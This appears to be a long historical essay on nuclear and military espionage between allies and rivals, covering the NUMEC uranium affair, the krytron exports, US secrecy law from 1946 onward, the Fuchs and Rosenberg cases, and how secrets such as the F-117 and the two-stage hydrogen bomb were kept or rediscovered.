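The best-proven transfer of nuclear-related equipment from the United States to Israel is the shipment of krytrons in the early 1980s. A krytron is a fast electronic switch that can fire a bomb's detonators at the same instant, though it also has civilian uses. In 1985 a grand jury indicted Richard Smyth, a California engineer, for shipping about 800 of them to Israel without export licenses. He fled before trial, but Spanish police arrested him in 2001, and he pleaded guilty in an American court. Israel said it had wanted the switches for non-nuclear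 purposes, and it returned the unused ones. Smyth's plea establishes that the export was illegal, but not what Israel did with the krytrons.

Smyth was a trusted insider. According to MERIP's *Exporting Nuclear Triggers* (1987), he was indicted just after returning from a meeting of a NATO advisory group on aerospace research. MERIP also quotes an unnamed American intelligence source who said that Smyth had earlier obtained parts for Israel's Jericho missile, including rocket casings that the State Department had refused to let Israel have. The source claimed to have helped him, but because the source is anonymous, nobody can check this, and the missile story remains an allegation.

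### The uranium missing from Apollo

A more serious suspicion, which nobody has proved, is that Israel took bomb-grade uranium from a private plant in Apollo, Pennsylvania, in the 1960s. The Nuclear Materials and Equipment Corporation (NUMEC) ran the plant, which made reactor fuel from highly enriched uranium belonging to the US government. Mattson reports in *The NUMEC Affair*, a collection of declassified documents, that the Atomic Energy Commission confirmed in early 1966 that 178 kilograms of uranium-235 had gone missing since the plant opened. Known processing losses could account for about 84 kilograms, which left 93.8 unexplained. NUMEC paid for the missing uranium but maintained that other processing losses explained the rest.

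Later totals are larger and less certain. Gilinsky and Mattson (2014) write in *Did Israel steal bomb-grade uranium from the United States?* that more than 330 kilograms were missing by 1968. Mattson's own collection gives 269 kilograms for about that time, and the total reaches 337 kilograms only when the plant was dismantled under a later owner.

NUMEC's president, Zalman Shapiro, was a chemist who had helped develop the reactor for the first nuclear submarine. He had close ties to Israel, and his company regularly sent nuclear shipments there that the commission did not check. The commission's staff admitted in 1966 that their accounting system relied on people being honest and might miss a deliberate theft. In September 1968 four Israelis linked to intelligence visited the plant, including Rafi Eitan, who later ran LAKAM. The visit looks suspicious, but it can't explain the original loss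 because it came more than three years after the inventory that first revealed the shortage.

The strongest evidence comes from samples that the CIA reportedly collected in 1968 near Dimona, the site of Israel's secret reactor. The samples reportedly contained uranium enriched to 97.7 percent. Only a government plant in Portsmouth, Ohio, enriched uranium to that level, solely for naval reactors, and NUMEC processed it into fuel. But the CIA has published neither the analysis nor the name of the laboratory. The journalist Seymour Hersh wrote that Carl Duckett, the CIA official who had briefed regulators on the case, acknowledged that there was no meaningful match with NUMEC's uranium. Mattson rejects Hersh's account. Even a perfect match would show only where the uranium was enriched, not which fuel plant it came from.

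In 1980 a former employee told the FBI that one night in early 1965 he had seen armed strangers loading canisters onto a truck, and papers for a ship bound for Israel. His account is specific, but he gave it fifteen years later, after the plant's new owner had fired him.

People who have studied the case still disagree about how strong the evidence is. FAS's *GAO Report on the 1965 NUMEC Affair Declassified* describes a secret 1978 review in which Congress's auditors could not say whether anyone had diverted the uranium, partly because the CIA and the FBI withheld documents. A White House official who heard the CIA's evidence in 1977 called it "persuasive, though not conclusive", and Mattson reaches a similar verdict. In *Sometimes Major Violations of Nuclear Security Get Ignored*, the former nuclear regulator Gilinsky goes further and considers Israel's guilt proven beyond a reasonable doubt.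 That conclusion is too strong while the sample data stay secret. Prosecutors never charged Shapiro, who died in 2016.

### American intelligence on Israel and France

The United States had reason to look around Dimona because Israel had misled it about the site. *The U.S. Discovery of Israel's Secret Nuclear Project* (Cohen and Burr, 2015) explains that Israel kept the reactor secret mainly from Washington, which might have pressed France, the supplier, to stop the project or accept inspections. American diplomats probably first heard of it from an American businessman in late July 1960, at least two years after construction began. That September, the US ambassador flew near the site in a helicopter with Addy Cohen, an Israeli treasury official, who said it was a textile plant. Addy Cohen said decades later that he had made this up on the spot, and that there really was a textile plant in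 the area.

In December 1960 American intelligence agencies concluded that producing plutonium for weapons was at least one major purpose of Israel's nuclear site at Dimona. Cohen and Burr think the project might not have survived if the Americans had found it a year or two earlier. This is plausible, since Israel depended on France for the reactor and on Norway for heavy water, but France had its own reasons for helping.

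President Kennedy then insisted on regular visits to the reactor, as Cohen and Burr describe in *Kennedy, Dimona and the Nuclear Proliferation Problem*. The visits did not reveal a weapons program. According to Haaretz, the American team that visited in 1964 found the reactor ambitious for a country of Israel's means but judged its current purpose peaceful. A host can prepare for a visit, which is one reason for an ally to keep collecting evidence in secret.

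The United States began watching the French nuclear program before France decided to build a bomb. Richelson (2006), in *Intelligence and the French Nuclear Weapons Program*, recounts how an American and British unit entered a part of Germany in April 1945 that French forces were about to occupy. The unit seized leading German nuclear scientists and an experimental reactor, partly to keep them from France. In 1946 the Manhattan Project's intelligence section was already reporting on French laboratories and the French search for uranium. American agencies later gathered intelligence from informants, intercepted messages, satellites and ships near the Pacific test site. U-2 spy planes also took off from an aircraft carrier to photograph the site.

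Much of this work went into forecasting. In late 1959, shortly before the first French test in February 1960, the CIA's *The French Nuclear Weapons Program* estimated how much plutonium France would produce and when its Pierrelatte enrichment plant would start operating. The forecasts were not always accurate. In July 1963 the agencies thought France was probably not planning a land-based intermediate-range missile, but they reversed that judgment by the following April. The documents Richelson collected show the Americans tracking French progress, with no sign that they copied French designs, which would have been of little use to a country so far ahead.

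Washington also suspected France of helping Israel get the bomb, according to the Wilson Center's *French Nuclear Weapons and Delivery Capabilities* (1968). The French knew the Americans were watching. In 1965 a French weekly, quoted in NZPA-Reuter's *French Warned Of American Spies*, said French security services knew of more than 60 CIA agents and had orders to look beyond spies from Eastern Europe. An American military aircraft had recently flown over Pierrelatte.

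Four years later President Nixon's government decided it could not stop the French program and began quietly helping it. American officials gave "negative guidance", which according to DefenceTalk meant telling the French whether their projects were heading in the right direction. This got around a US law against direct nuclear assistance.

### French intelligence and American aerospace firms

France spied on American companies largely to help its own industry. Pierre Marion, a former head of its foreign intelligence service, the DGSE, called this "an essential way for France to keep abreast of international commerce and technology". Nolan's *French Espionage* quotes him and describes the methods, which included hidden microphones in hotel rooms and recruits in the French offices of American firms. Nolan's business sold protection against such spying, and he makes mistakes, such as saying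 that President Mitterrand reorganized French intelligence in 1968, thirteen years before Mitterrand took office. But Marion's remark is an admission by someone who ran the service. The Independent reported that one of his successors, Claude Silberzahn, told German television that the secret services of all the big democracies did the same.

In 1993 a French list of intelligence targets became public. The targets fit France's commercial interests as a seller of rockets and satellites. One of the top priorities was General Dynamics' Atlas rocket, which competed with Europe's Ariane. The list also covered strategic missiles, missile defense and reentry vehicles. The CIA warned 49 American companies, and Hughes Aircraft withdrew from that year's Paris Air Show. The Los Angeles Times' *Hughes Cancels Plans to Participate in Air Show* reports that Hughes's chairman said the documents still needed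 verification. The Christian Science Monitor's *French Riled by US Claims Of Industrial Espionage* reports that a spokesman for the French aerospace industry called the affair a pretext for attacking the show.

The list, if genuine, is good evidence of what French intelligence wanted, but not of what it obtained. The Independent reported that Hughes had recently lost a $258 million satellite contract to a French competitor, but the competitor could have won the contract without help from spies.

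Nolan's main case is a completed theft whose sponsor is uncertain. In July 1990 Marc Goldberg, a French engineer at a small software company in Palo Alto, copied its source code onto tape a week before he was due to leave. Police arrested him at the San Francisco airport as he tried to board a flight to Paris. The software managed financial risk for banks and had nothing to do with weapons. Goldberg had come to America under a French government program that paid him and required monthly reports on his employers' technology. The French consulate denied any connection with the theft, though its consul had tried to get the charges dropped.

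Claims about the total benefit are much weaker. GAO's 1992 testimony *Economic Espionage* said that spying had saved the Soviet Union, France and Israel billions of dollars and many years of research. Cooper's 1996 statement similarly assumed that an ally could get advanced weapons by theft without paying for research and development. That is hard to reconcile with the trouble that Soviet, British and Chinese engineers had in copying designs. Cooper referred to the allies only by letter. A note on the FAS copy of GAO's *Economic Espionage* (1996) repeats a rumor that the most aggressive, "Country A", was Israel and that "Country B" was France. *Israel's Economic Espionage in the United States* wrongly presents the identification of Israel as GAO's own finding.

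### Friendly interest in AUKUS

Under the AUKUS agreement, the United States and Britain are to help Australia acquire nuclear-powered submarines, and the three countries are to develop other military technology together. In February 2025, Mike Burgess, the head of Australia's security service, ASIO, said that AUKUS would remain a priority target for foreign intelligence collection, "including by countries we consider friendly" (Burgess 2025, *ASIO Annual Threat Assessment 2025*). He said foreign services wanted to learn about the submarines' capabilities and how Australia meant to use them.

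Burgess repeated the warning in June 2026, adding that AUKUS was the top target for some countries, including friendly ones. Defence Connect's *AUKUS, defence industry targeted by foreign adversaries, says ASIO boss* reports his example of a spy who posed online as a consultant and approached an Australian with a security clearance. The spy asked about the project's progress and cost, and about relations between the three governments. Burgess did not say whether that spy worked for a friendly country. He is in a position to know, but outsiders have only his word, because he has named no friendly state and described no theft by one.

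### Penalties for friends and enemies

Courts have not always been gentle with people who helped a friendly country.

| Person | Country that benefited, or would have | Sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Frauenknecht (1971) | Israel | 4½ years' hard labor |
| Pollard (1987) | Israel | Life; released after 30 years |
| Goldberg (1991) | France, allegedly | 1 year, suspended; 1,000 hours of community service |
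| Smyth (2002) | Israel | 40 months |
| Fuchs (1950) | Soviet Union | 14 years |
| Su Bin (2016) | China | 46 months |
| Xu Yanjun (2022) | China | 20 years |

Jonathan Pollard, a US Navy intelligence analyst who spied for LAKAM, received a heavier sentence than Klaus Fuchs. Frauenknecht's sentence was longer than Su Bin's, but shorter than the seven years the prosecution had asked for and the 20 that Swiss law allowed. Swiss judges gave suspended terms of three and five months to two men who copied documents for Israel at an Egyptian-controlled engine company in Zurich, according to JTA's *Two Sentenced in Switzerland on Charges of Spying for Israel*.

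Governments caught spying on allies faced few consequences. Switzerland expelled Israel's military attaché over the Mirage papers, but in 1979 and 1980 Swiss pilots trained on Mirages with Israeli instructors because the Swiss defense ministry wanted to learn from Israel's experience with the aircraft, according to JTA's *Furor over Swiss-Israeli Connection* (1982). Britain, by contrast, expelled or barred 105 Soviet officials in the year of Frauenknecht's conviction, though in response to a far larger spying operation. When France publicly accused five CIA officers of attempted bribery in 1995, The Nation called the accusation a breach of etiquette between allies and suspected that the interior minister wanted to distract voters from a scandal.

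The NUMEC case shows how far a government may go to avoid a quarrel with an ally. The FBI was not ordered to investigate the missing uranium until 1976, a decade after the Atomic Energy Commission had confirmed the loss. In August 1977, with the secretary of state about to travel to the Middle East, President Carter's national security adviser wrote of trying to keep attention "away from the CIA's information". The long silence was only partly due to friendship with Israel, as the commission had also feared that an investigation would expose its poor control over bomb material held by private companies.

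A government can withhold more from an ally than from an enemy, but doing so also hurts the government itself. The United States had no joint fighter program with China to cancel over the Su Bin case. It did give Israel economic aid, and Eisenhower's officials considered cutting that aid over the Dimona reactor, but they apparently never did.

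## How spy revelations changed secrecy law and allied cooperation

The Atomic Energy Act, which President Truman signed in August 1946, stopped American officials from sharing nuclear secrets with any other country, including Britain, which had helped the United States build the atomic bomb. The law was partly a response to a Soviet spy ring in Canada that newspapers had reported six months earlier, but the US government had been planning tight control of the bomb before the public heard of any atomic spy.

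### What the Canadian spy case changed

Igor Gouzenko defected in Ottawa in September 1945. The Canadian prime minister told Truman about it within weeks, but neither leader told the public. *A tale of openness and secrecy* (Wellerstein, 2012) recounts that in October Truman asked Congress to act quickly on atomic energy, which he called "too dangerous to fit into any of our usual concepts".

The Army already had a bill, known as May-Johnson after its sponsors. According to *Liminal 1946* (Wellerstein, 2013), General Groves assumed Congress would pass it. Scientists from the Manhattan Project lobbied against it because they did not want the Army in charge, and Truman withdrew his support. In December Senator Brien McMahon introduced a more liberal replacement.

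The spy case reached the press in February 1946. Wellerstein says Groves leaked it. Groves was not very worried about the ring itself, because he had kept the Canadians away from anything he considered important, but the news badly damaged the campaign against secrecy. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy later concluded that only one member of the ring, Alan Nunn May, had given the Soviets atomic information.

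McMahon's committee was holding hearings when the story broke. It rewrote the bill in April, and the House of Representatives made it harsher still.

| Version | Secrecy rules |
|---|---|
| May-Johnson, October 1945 | A new commission makes its own secrecy rules, much as the Army and Navy did |
| McMahon, December 1945 | Basic science is free; the commission may restrict technical information under the Espionage Act |
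| McMahon, revised April 1946 | All data on bombs, their materials and nuclear power are secret until the commission releases them |
| Final law, August 1946 | The same, with FBI investigations of people who have access, and death or life imprisonment for the worst offenses |

McMahon's first bill allowed some restrictions and gave the government a monopoly on the material for bombs. Wellerstein overstates how liberal the bill was when he writes that it had no secrecy provisions at all.

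The committee also had reasons for the April changes that were unrelated to Canada. The secretary of war had warned it that the Espionage Act of 1917 did not clearly cover discoveries by private citizens or people who passed on secrets without meaning harm. Senators had failed to find a workable line between basic science and technique. TIME's *The Congress* reported that after five months of argument, they agreed that the country should keep the secret but were still arguing over whether soldiers or civilians should guard it.

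Physics Today's *The conundrums of atomic secrecy* suggests that the new legal category might never have existed if Groves had not leaked the story. That may be true, but Congress would probably still have passed a strict law without the spy case. The scandal weakened the people who might have made the law less strict. Wellerstein says that by April the scientists' movement had lost momentum and wanted any law that kept the military from taking full control.

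### Information that is secret from birth

The April revision created Restricted Data, the legal category for nuclear information. Most government secrets begin when an official decides that a document needs protection. Quist explains in *Security Classification of Information* that anything fitting the definition of Restricted Data is instead secret from the moment it exists, and officials have only the power to release it. Lawyers and officials later described this as "born secret" or "born classified", though the Act used neither phrase.

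The information doesn't have to belong to the government either. On this reading, a private scientist who worked out a bomb design at home would have created a secret she had no right to share. Quist notes that she might not even be allowed to keep it, because she lacked a security clearance. The government has long read the law this way, but Congress never said plainly whether "all data" included data from private citizens.

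Nine physicists at the University of Pennsylvania had raised this problem before the law passed. None had worked on the bomb, but they held seminars on how it functioned, using published papers and the *Smyth Report*, and sent a book to a publisher in early 1946. One chapter mentioned implosion, which was still secret. Norris Bradbury, the director of Los Alamos, advised the War Department not to comment, because asking for particular cuts would confirm that those passages were correct. Wellerstein writes that the project had faced this dilemma since its early days. Groves still insisted that the physicists remove the section on bomb design, and they agreed.

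The law also discouraged people from discussing material that was not secret. Enrico Fermi, who had built the first reactor, told Congress in 1949 that he avoided atomic energy in his physics lectures at Chicago. He had a fair idea of what was secret, but he didn't want a student to ask a question he could not answer.

### The end of wartime sharing

Roosevelt and Churchill agreed in 1943 to pool their atomic work, and in 1944 to keep doing so after the war. In November 1945, Truman, the British prime minister Clement Attlee and the Canadian prime minister promised "full and effective cooperation". But when Attlee asked for help with building production plants, Truman refused in April 1946, more than three months before he signed the Atomic Energy Act. His government had therefore begun the break before the law made it permanent.

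The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* listed reciprocal sharing of industrial information among its aims, but only once there were effective safeguards against military use, and none existed. McMahon later said he had not known about the wartime agreements and would have written the bill differently if he had. May's British nationality can't have helped allied cooperation, but secrecy among the wartime leaders also damaged it, because Congress voted without knowing what Roosevelt had promised.

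Britain responded by building its own bomb. In January 1948 Britain and the United States agreed on a narrow exchange, mostly of scientific information, because the Americans wanted more uranium ore and wanted Britain to give up its wartime right to veto use of the bomb.

Australia lost access for a different reason. The Venona decrypts showed that sources in Australia's foreign ministry had given the Soviets British papers on postwar strategy. The papers were not about nuclear weapons, but in 1948 the United States stopped sending classified information to Australia. This alarmed the British, who were building a rocket range there and needed American missile data. British officials pressed the Australian prime minister, Ben Chifley, to reform his country's security, but to protect Venona they gave him a false account of how they knew about the leak. Chifley founded the security service ASIO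 in March 1949, and the Americans relaxed the ban in stages.

The arrest of Klaus Fuchs did more harm to Britain. After the Soviet test of August 1949, American, British and Canadian officials had begun to discuss a much closer partnership. Under the plan being discussed, the United States would make most of the bombs, British scientists would work at American laboratories, and Britain would get some of the weapons. British police arrested Fuchs on 2 February 1950, and the talks stopped. Dean Acheson, the American secretary of state, later wrote that they had gone into a "deep freeze".

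The negotiations might have failed even without Fuchs, since several American senators disliked the plan and the British were reluctant to give up their own production. His arrest gave opponents an argument that was very hard to answer. The physicist Bruno Pontecorvo fled to the Soviet Union in the autumn of 1950, and Donald Maclean, a British diplomat who had handled atomic business in Washington, disappeared in May 1951. Britain introduced deeper background checks, called positive vetting, in 1952, partly because of American pressure.

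In April 1951 the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy claimed that, as far as anyone knew, American security had not been breached since mid-1946 and that the later breaches were British. The new law was only partly responsible for this, because Gouzenko's defection, and that of the American courier Elizabeth Bentley two months later, had led Moscow to shut down much of its American network before Congress acted. The Americans had also relied on British assurances when they admitted Fuchs, so they were partly responsible for the original mistake.

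### The Rosenberg trial

The trial of Julius and Ethel Rosenberg opened in New York in March 1951. Prosecutors used the Espionage Act of 1917 because the couple's alleged offenses predated the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. The 1917 act allowed the death penalty for spying in wartime, even for an ally.

To use Ethel's brother David Greenglass as a witness, the government had to let him describe part of the bomb in court. Wellerstein notes that officials had once placed implosion among the facts they meant never to release, but declassified it for the trial. The Soviet Union had already tested an implosion bomb by then, so the disclosure probably did little harm. When prosecutors introduced Greenglass's sketch, the defense lawyer asked the judge to seal it, apparently hoping to show the jury that his clients were patriotic.

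The jury convicted the Rosenbergs on 29 March. A week later Judge Irving Kaufman sentenced both to death, calling their crime "worse than murder" and blaming them for the war in Korea. He gave their co-defendant Morton Sobell, an engineer, 30 years. Greenglass received 15 years, and prosecutors never charged his wife Ruth. The Rosenbergs died in the electric chair on 19 June 1953.

Kaufman's reasoning is weak, since Greenglass was a lesser source and the bomb's influence on the invasion of South Korea is doubtful. Fuchs's 14-year sentence was the maximum under British law for giving secrets to a country that was not an enemy at the time. The difference between his sentence and the Rosenbergs' reflects each country's law and mood far more than the value of what each spy passed on.

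The decrypted telegrams support the verdict on Julius. The case against Ethel was much weaker. Greenglass testified that she had typed his notes, but decades later he told a journalist that he did not remember her doing so and had said it to protect his wife.

### The removal of Qian Xuesen

The search for Communists after Fuchs's arrest also affected people never shown to be spies. Qian Xuesen, a Chinese-born engineer at the California Institute of Technology, had helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory and advised the US military on rockets. In June 1950 the Army withdrew his security clearance because the FBI believed he had belonged to the Communist Party in the 1930s, which he denied. After he decided to return to China, officials seized his papers and detained him for about two weeks.

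The government wanted to deport Qian as a Communist but also feared what he knew. It kept him in the country under restrictions for five years so that his knowledge would go out of date. He left in 1955, while American and Chinese diplomats were negotiating over Americans held in China. The next year he took charge of China's new missile research academy, and he later led the country's missile program.

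Dan Kimball, a senior Navy official who knew Qian, called his removal "the stupidest thing this country ever did". Kimball had a strong case. Prosecutors never charged Qian with espionage, and he had applied for American citizenship in 1949. In trying to stop leaks, the United States gave a rival an experienced scientist who could train others, something the rival could not have gotten from stolen drawings.

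It is harder to say how much time China gained. Qian might have gone home eventually, and the Soviet Union gave China missiles and training in the late 1950s. The first missile China built, in 1960, was a copy of a Soviet one. Qian's value probably grew after the Soviet advisers left that year, when China needed people who could organize a program of its own.

### The return to cooperation

Congress loosened the secrecy rules before it fully trusted its allies. A 1951 amendment allowed the United States to share some information about uranium processing and reactors if the president certified that sharing it was safe. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 went much further. President Eisenhower wanted to offer other countries peaceful nuclear technology, and American companies wanted to build power reactors.

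Quist shows how small changes of wording gave officials more room for judgment in releasing data. The 1946 law allowed release only if it would not "adversely affect" the country's security, while the 1954 law allowed it if it posed no "undue risk". Data were still secret from the moment they were created. The 1954 law also moved some information on the military use of weapons into a new category, Formerly Restricted Data. Despite its name, this information is still secret, but soldiers can see it with ordinary military clearances.

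The policy on reactors changed more than the definition of a secret did. In 1946 Congress assumed that helping a country build reactors also helped it build bombs. The 1954 law accepted this risk and relied on inspections and other safeguards to keep nuclear material out of weapons.

The United States and Britain resumed their military partnership in 1958. Britain had tested a hydrogen bomb in 1957, and the Soviet launch of the Sputnik satellite that October made Eisenhower more eager to pool scientific effort. Congress amended the law to let the United States share weapon designs with allies that had already made "substantial progress" on their own, a condition only Britain met. The two governments signed a mutual defense agreement on 3 July 1958, and Britain soon adapted an American warhead design for its own bombs.

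The twelve-year break delayed the British bomb and made it more expensive, but did not prevent it. Under the 1958 rule, an ally had to build nuclear weapons before it could receive help with them. That made sense if the aim was to avoid creating new nuclear powers, but it also rewarded Britain for the program that the 1946 law had pushed it into.

### The law against a publisher

For thirty years the government rarely had to test its power over private citizens, because most of them cooperated. In 1950 the Atomic Energy Commission asked *Scientific American* to cut several sentences from the physicist Hans Bethe's article on the hydrogen bomb. The editors agreed, and 3,000 printed copies were destroyed. In the 1960s four companies stopped private research on uranium centrifuges at the commission's request, although one of them had no other business.

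In 1979 *The Progressive*, a small political magazine, planned to publish an article by Howard Morland, a freelance journalist who had used public documents and interviews to work out how a hydrogen bomb functions. Morland had no clearance and had seen no secret papers. The Department of Energy, which had inherited the Atomic Energy Commission's secrecy powers, said that about a fifth of the text was Restricted Data and offered to rewrite it. When the editors declined, the government sued. A federal judge in Wisconsin ordered the magazine not to publish, reasoning that the right to life came before freedom of the press.

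The order held for about six months. During the case, the magazine discovered that a mistakenly declassified document with similar information had been on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library for years. Four government scientists wrote to a senator complaining about the department's use of its powers, and the department classified their letter. In September a Wisconsin newspaper, the *Madison Press Connection*, printed a letter by Chuck Hansen, a computer programmer who had worked out much of the same material from published sources. The government dropped the suit, and *The Progressive* published Morland's article in November. A year later the Justice Department said it would not prosecute anyone.

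Because the case ended early, no higher court decided whether the law can constitutionally silence a private citizen. Wellerstein thinks it probably cannot. The law's practical limits are clearer. The government can stop an article only if it learns of it in advance, and by suing, it revealed publicly that Morland had got something right. The judge could restrain one magazine but could not stop other people from doing the same research in a library.

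The law still has force against companies, because a company that needs licenses and government customers has much more to lose than a journalist does. In June 2001 the secretary of energy declared that private information on SILEX, a method of enriching uranium with lasers, was Restricted Data. According to Quist, this was the first such decision under rules the department had issued in 1998.

### The reorganization after the W88 alarm

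In 1999 Congress responded to suspected Chinese spying by changing who ran the weapons laboratories. That June, with the W88 warhead and Wen Ho Lee in the news, the president's intelligence advisers called the Department of Energy a "dysfunctional bureaucracy" and recommended a more independent agency for nuclear weapons. According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress passed the law creating the National Nuclear Security Administration in September, and the agency began work within the department on 1 March 2000.

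Congress passed the reorganization before the W88 investigators turned to the Defense Department and its contractors, which the law did not cover. The laboratories had security problems, including Lee's copying of files, so reform was reasonable even if the W88 leak came from somewhere else.

The new agency did not solve those problems. In 2000 two computer drives with weapons data went missing at Los Alamos and turned up behind a photocopier. In 2012 an 82-year-old nun and two other protesters cut through the fences at Oak Ridge and reached the building that holds the country's highly enriched uranium. A panel appointed by Congress concluded in 2014 that the reform had failed to create the effective organization lawmakers wanted.

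### Why the rules last, and the case for them

The scientists and administrators who introduced wartime secrecy expected its harshest rules to be temporary, according to Physics Today. But the Atomic Energy Commission adopted the Manhattan Project's declassification system at its first meeting, in November 1946. The Soviet test three years later ended the nuclear monopoly that Congress had written the law to protect, but the law's Restricted Data category survived. Rindzevičiūtė (2023), in *RJISSF Roundtable 15-11*, quotes Wellerstein's description of secrecy as "a regime", a set of ideas, activities and organizations that work to make it real. On his account, these persist after the original reasons for them weaken.

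By law, nuclear information stays secret by default, and an official who releases it has to take responsibility. Officials can easily release a document later if they were wrong to keep it secret, but they cannot take back one they have published. Other kinds of secrecy have also grown. In 2015 American officials made 53,425 new decisions to classify information and reused already classified material in new documents 52.8 million times. The classification system cost almost $17 billion in 2016, most of it for secrets unrelated to nuclear weapons.

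Supporters of strict control can accept all this and still argue that it is worthwhile. Wellerstein quotes Groves as saying in 1948 that he could not see how to keep the knowledge from spreading "except to have a complete iron curtain". Groves exaggerated, because a government can benefit from secrecy without stopping every leak. Delaying a hostile state by a year, or making it test more designs, may be worth a great deal when the weapon can destroy a city.

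Centrifuges are the best evidence for this view. In 1960 the commission worried that they would let a country enrich uranium cheaply in small, easily hidden plants. A.Q. Khan later proved the commission right, but he used European designs, which American secrecy law could not protect.

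## Weapons secrets that held or were rediscovered

Most of what historians know about weapons secrecy comes from thefts that were discovered. Secrets that held attract little notice, because there is no trial to report and no spy's biography to write, so secrecy looks weaker than it was. Undiscovered thefts have the opposite effect, because historians can't count them.

A hypothetical example shows how large the distortion can be. Suppose governments keep 100 weapons secrets, rivals steal 20, and the owners discover 10 of those thefts. If published accounts cover the 10 known thefts and two of the secrets that seem safe, readers will conclude that rivals stole 83 percent. A researcher who checks the files on all 100 will find a theft in 10 percent. The true figure is 20 percent, and nobody can calculate it without knowing how many thefts stayed hidden.

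Some thefts come to light very late, as Russell McNutt's did after 65 years, and others may never come to light. In a 2008 book, Thomas Reed and Danny Stillman claimed that an undiscovered spy at Los Alamos had given Moscow the secret of the hydrogen bomb. Physics Today's *Did the Soviets steal the hydrogen bomb idea from the US?* (2008) reported that historians called their case sketchy but worth investigating. It is almost impossible to prove that no such spy existed. A rival may also have reached the same idea independently, without any theft.

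### Hiding the atomic bomb from Germany and Japan

The Manhattan Project hid the atomic bomb from America's wartime enemies until the attack on Hiroshima. Ten German nuclear scientists heard the news at Farm Hall, an English country house where the British were holding them, and hidden microphones recorded their disbelief. Werner Heisenberg, the leading physicist in the German program, at first refused to believe that the weapon was an atomic bomb. The Japanese government sent its leading nuclear physicist, Yoshio Nishina, to Hiroshima to find out what had destroyed the city.

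The secret held despite much carelessness. FAS reports that, besides investigating leaks, the Army took action over more than 1,200 violations of its rules for handling classified material. Yet German and Japanese spies seem to have achieved little. Ord cautions that information about their efforts is hard to find, so an undetected Axis spy is conceivable. But the conversations at Farm Hall suggest that nothing important reached the scientists who could have used it.

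Germany and Japan also had little reason to look for an American bomb project. The German army had decided in 1942 that a bomb would take too long, and in 1943 physicists advising the Japanese navy concluded that even the United States could not build one in time for the war. Governments that believed this were unlikely to send their best spies to check.

Germany's mistake about graphite is the best evidence that secrecy itself hindered its program. Leo Szilard persuaded Enrico Fermi not to publish results that might have shown the Germans their error and spared them from relying on scarce heavy water. However, Soviet physicists did publish on graphite and heavy water, and Ord finds that the countries that most needed this work seem not to have noticed it. The Soviets themselves overlooked an American article on neptunium, the element that decays into plutonium, until their spies drew attention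 to plutonium three years later. Publication alone did not guarantee readers, though Fermi was famous enough that his paper would probably have found more.

This success therefore owed more to weak enemy effort than to good security. Secrecy probably mattered most in 1942, when the United States committed to building a bomb and Germany chose not to. If German leaders had learned of the American decision then, they might have reconsidered their own. By 1944 it would have been too late for them to catch up.

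The Soviet Union hid its own project from the Americans with much less isolation, keeping its main laboratory in Moscow. Ord recounts that the physicist Anatoly Alexandrov got lost on his first visit and asked some children for directions. One of them told him it was over the fence, "where they're making the atomic bomb". American intelligence had nobody nearby who could have heard this. Physics Today suggests that even the 1949 test might have stayed secret if the United States had not set up its long-range detection system in time.

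### The F-117

The F-117, built by Lockheed, was the first stealth aircraft to enter military service. It first flew in June 1981 and became operational in October 1983, but the Pentagon did not acknowledge it until November 1988, more than seven years after the first flight, when it released one blurred photograph. Pilots flew at night from Tonopah, a remote airfield in Nevada, and crews kept the aircraft in closed hangars by day, when satellites could have photographed them. Many of the staff commuted by chartered aircraft from Las Vegas and could not tell their families what they did.

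Lockheed built 59 F-117s for service, and the factory workers, mechanics, pilots and guards who knew about the aircraft must have numbered in the thousands, which was a small group for a combat aircraft. Most of them saw only part of the program. Far fewer understood the calculations behind the aircraft's shape or knew how visible it was to each type of radar.

Other countries knew that the United States was working on stealth. Defense Secretary Harold Brown announced in August 1980 that the country could build aircraft that radar had great difficulty detecting. Lockheed's engineers had used an American translation of Pyotr Ufimtsev's 1962 Soviet work on radar reflections. After an F-117 crashed in California in July 1986, newspapers reported that the Air Force had a secret force of stealth fighters, but the public still did not know what the aircraft looked like. A toy company sold a smooth,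 rounded model of the supposed aircraft that year, while the real one consisted of flat panels.

It is much harder to establish what Soviet intelligence knew. In 1984 Thomas Cavanagh, an engineer at Northrop, another maker of stealth aircraft, tried to sell secret documents to FBI agents he took for Soviet officers, and he went to prison. If he had reached real Soviet officers, his theft might not appear in the public record.

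The secrecy gave the Air Force several years to train pilots before other countries could study the aircraft, but it does not explain all of the F-117's later success. The Air Force had already shown the aircraft to the public when F-117s bombed Baghdad in January 1991. Seeing its shape did not enable Iraq to detect it, and Iraqi air defenses failed to shoot one down.

### Five countries and the hydrogen bomb

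A hydrogen bomb gets much of its power from fusion, the joining of light atomic nuclei, which requires enormous heat. A Japanese physicist, Tokutaro Hagiwara, suggested in a lecture in May 1941 that an atomic bomb might supply the heat, and Fermi proposed the same idea to Edward Teller that September. But for years nobody could find an arrangement that worked on a large scale. In early 1951 Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found one at Los Alamos, in which an atomic bomb sets off a physically separate second stage. The United States guarded this two-stage principle closely, yet four other countries had it by 1968.

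| Country | First atomic test | First full-scale two-stage test | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | July 1945 | November 1952 | 7.3 |
| Soviet Union | August 1949 | November 1955 | 6.2 |
| Britain | October 1952 | November 1957 | 5.1 |
| China | October 1964 | June 1967 | 2.7 |
| France | February 1960 | August 1968 | 8.5 |

The Soviet Union had also tested a different kind of hydrogen bomb in August 1953, a single-stage weapon about 20 times as powerful as the Nagasaki bomb. American experts usually refuse to call it a true hydrogen bomb because its power could not be increased indefinitely. In *The secret of the Soviet hydrogen bomb*, Wellerstein and Geist (2017) trace this refusal partly to American politics and argue that the weapon was more useful than its critics claimed.

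### What Fuchs gave the Soviets

Klaus Fuchs worked on the hydrogen bomb in his last months at Los Alamos. In May 1946 he and the mathematician John von Neumann filed a patent application for a new way to ignite the design that Teller then favored. Goncharov, who helped design the first Soviet two-stage bomb, recounts in *Beginnings of the Soviet H-Bomb Program* that Fuchs gave a detailed description of this work to a Soviet officer, Aleksandr Feklisov, in London on 13 March 1948. He says the papers played an exceptional role in the Soviet program. Stalin had a translation within six weeks, and in June the government ordered its scientists to find out whether such a bomb was feasible. It ordered them to develop one only after President Truman publicly announced the American program in January 1950.

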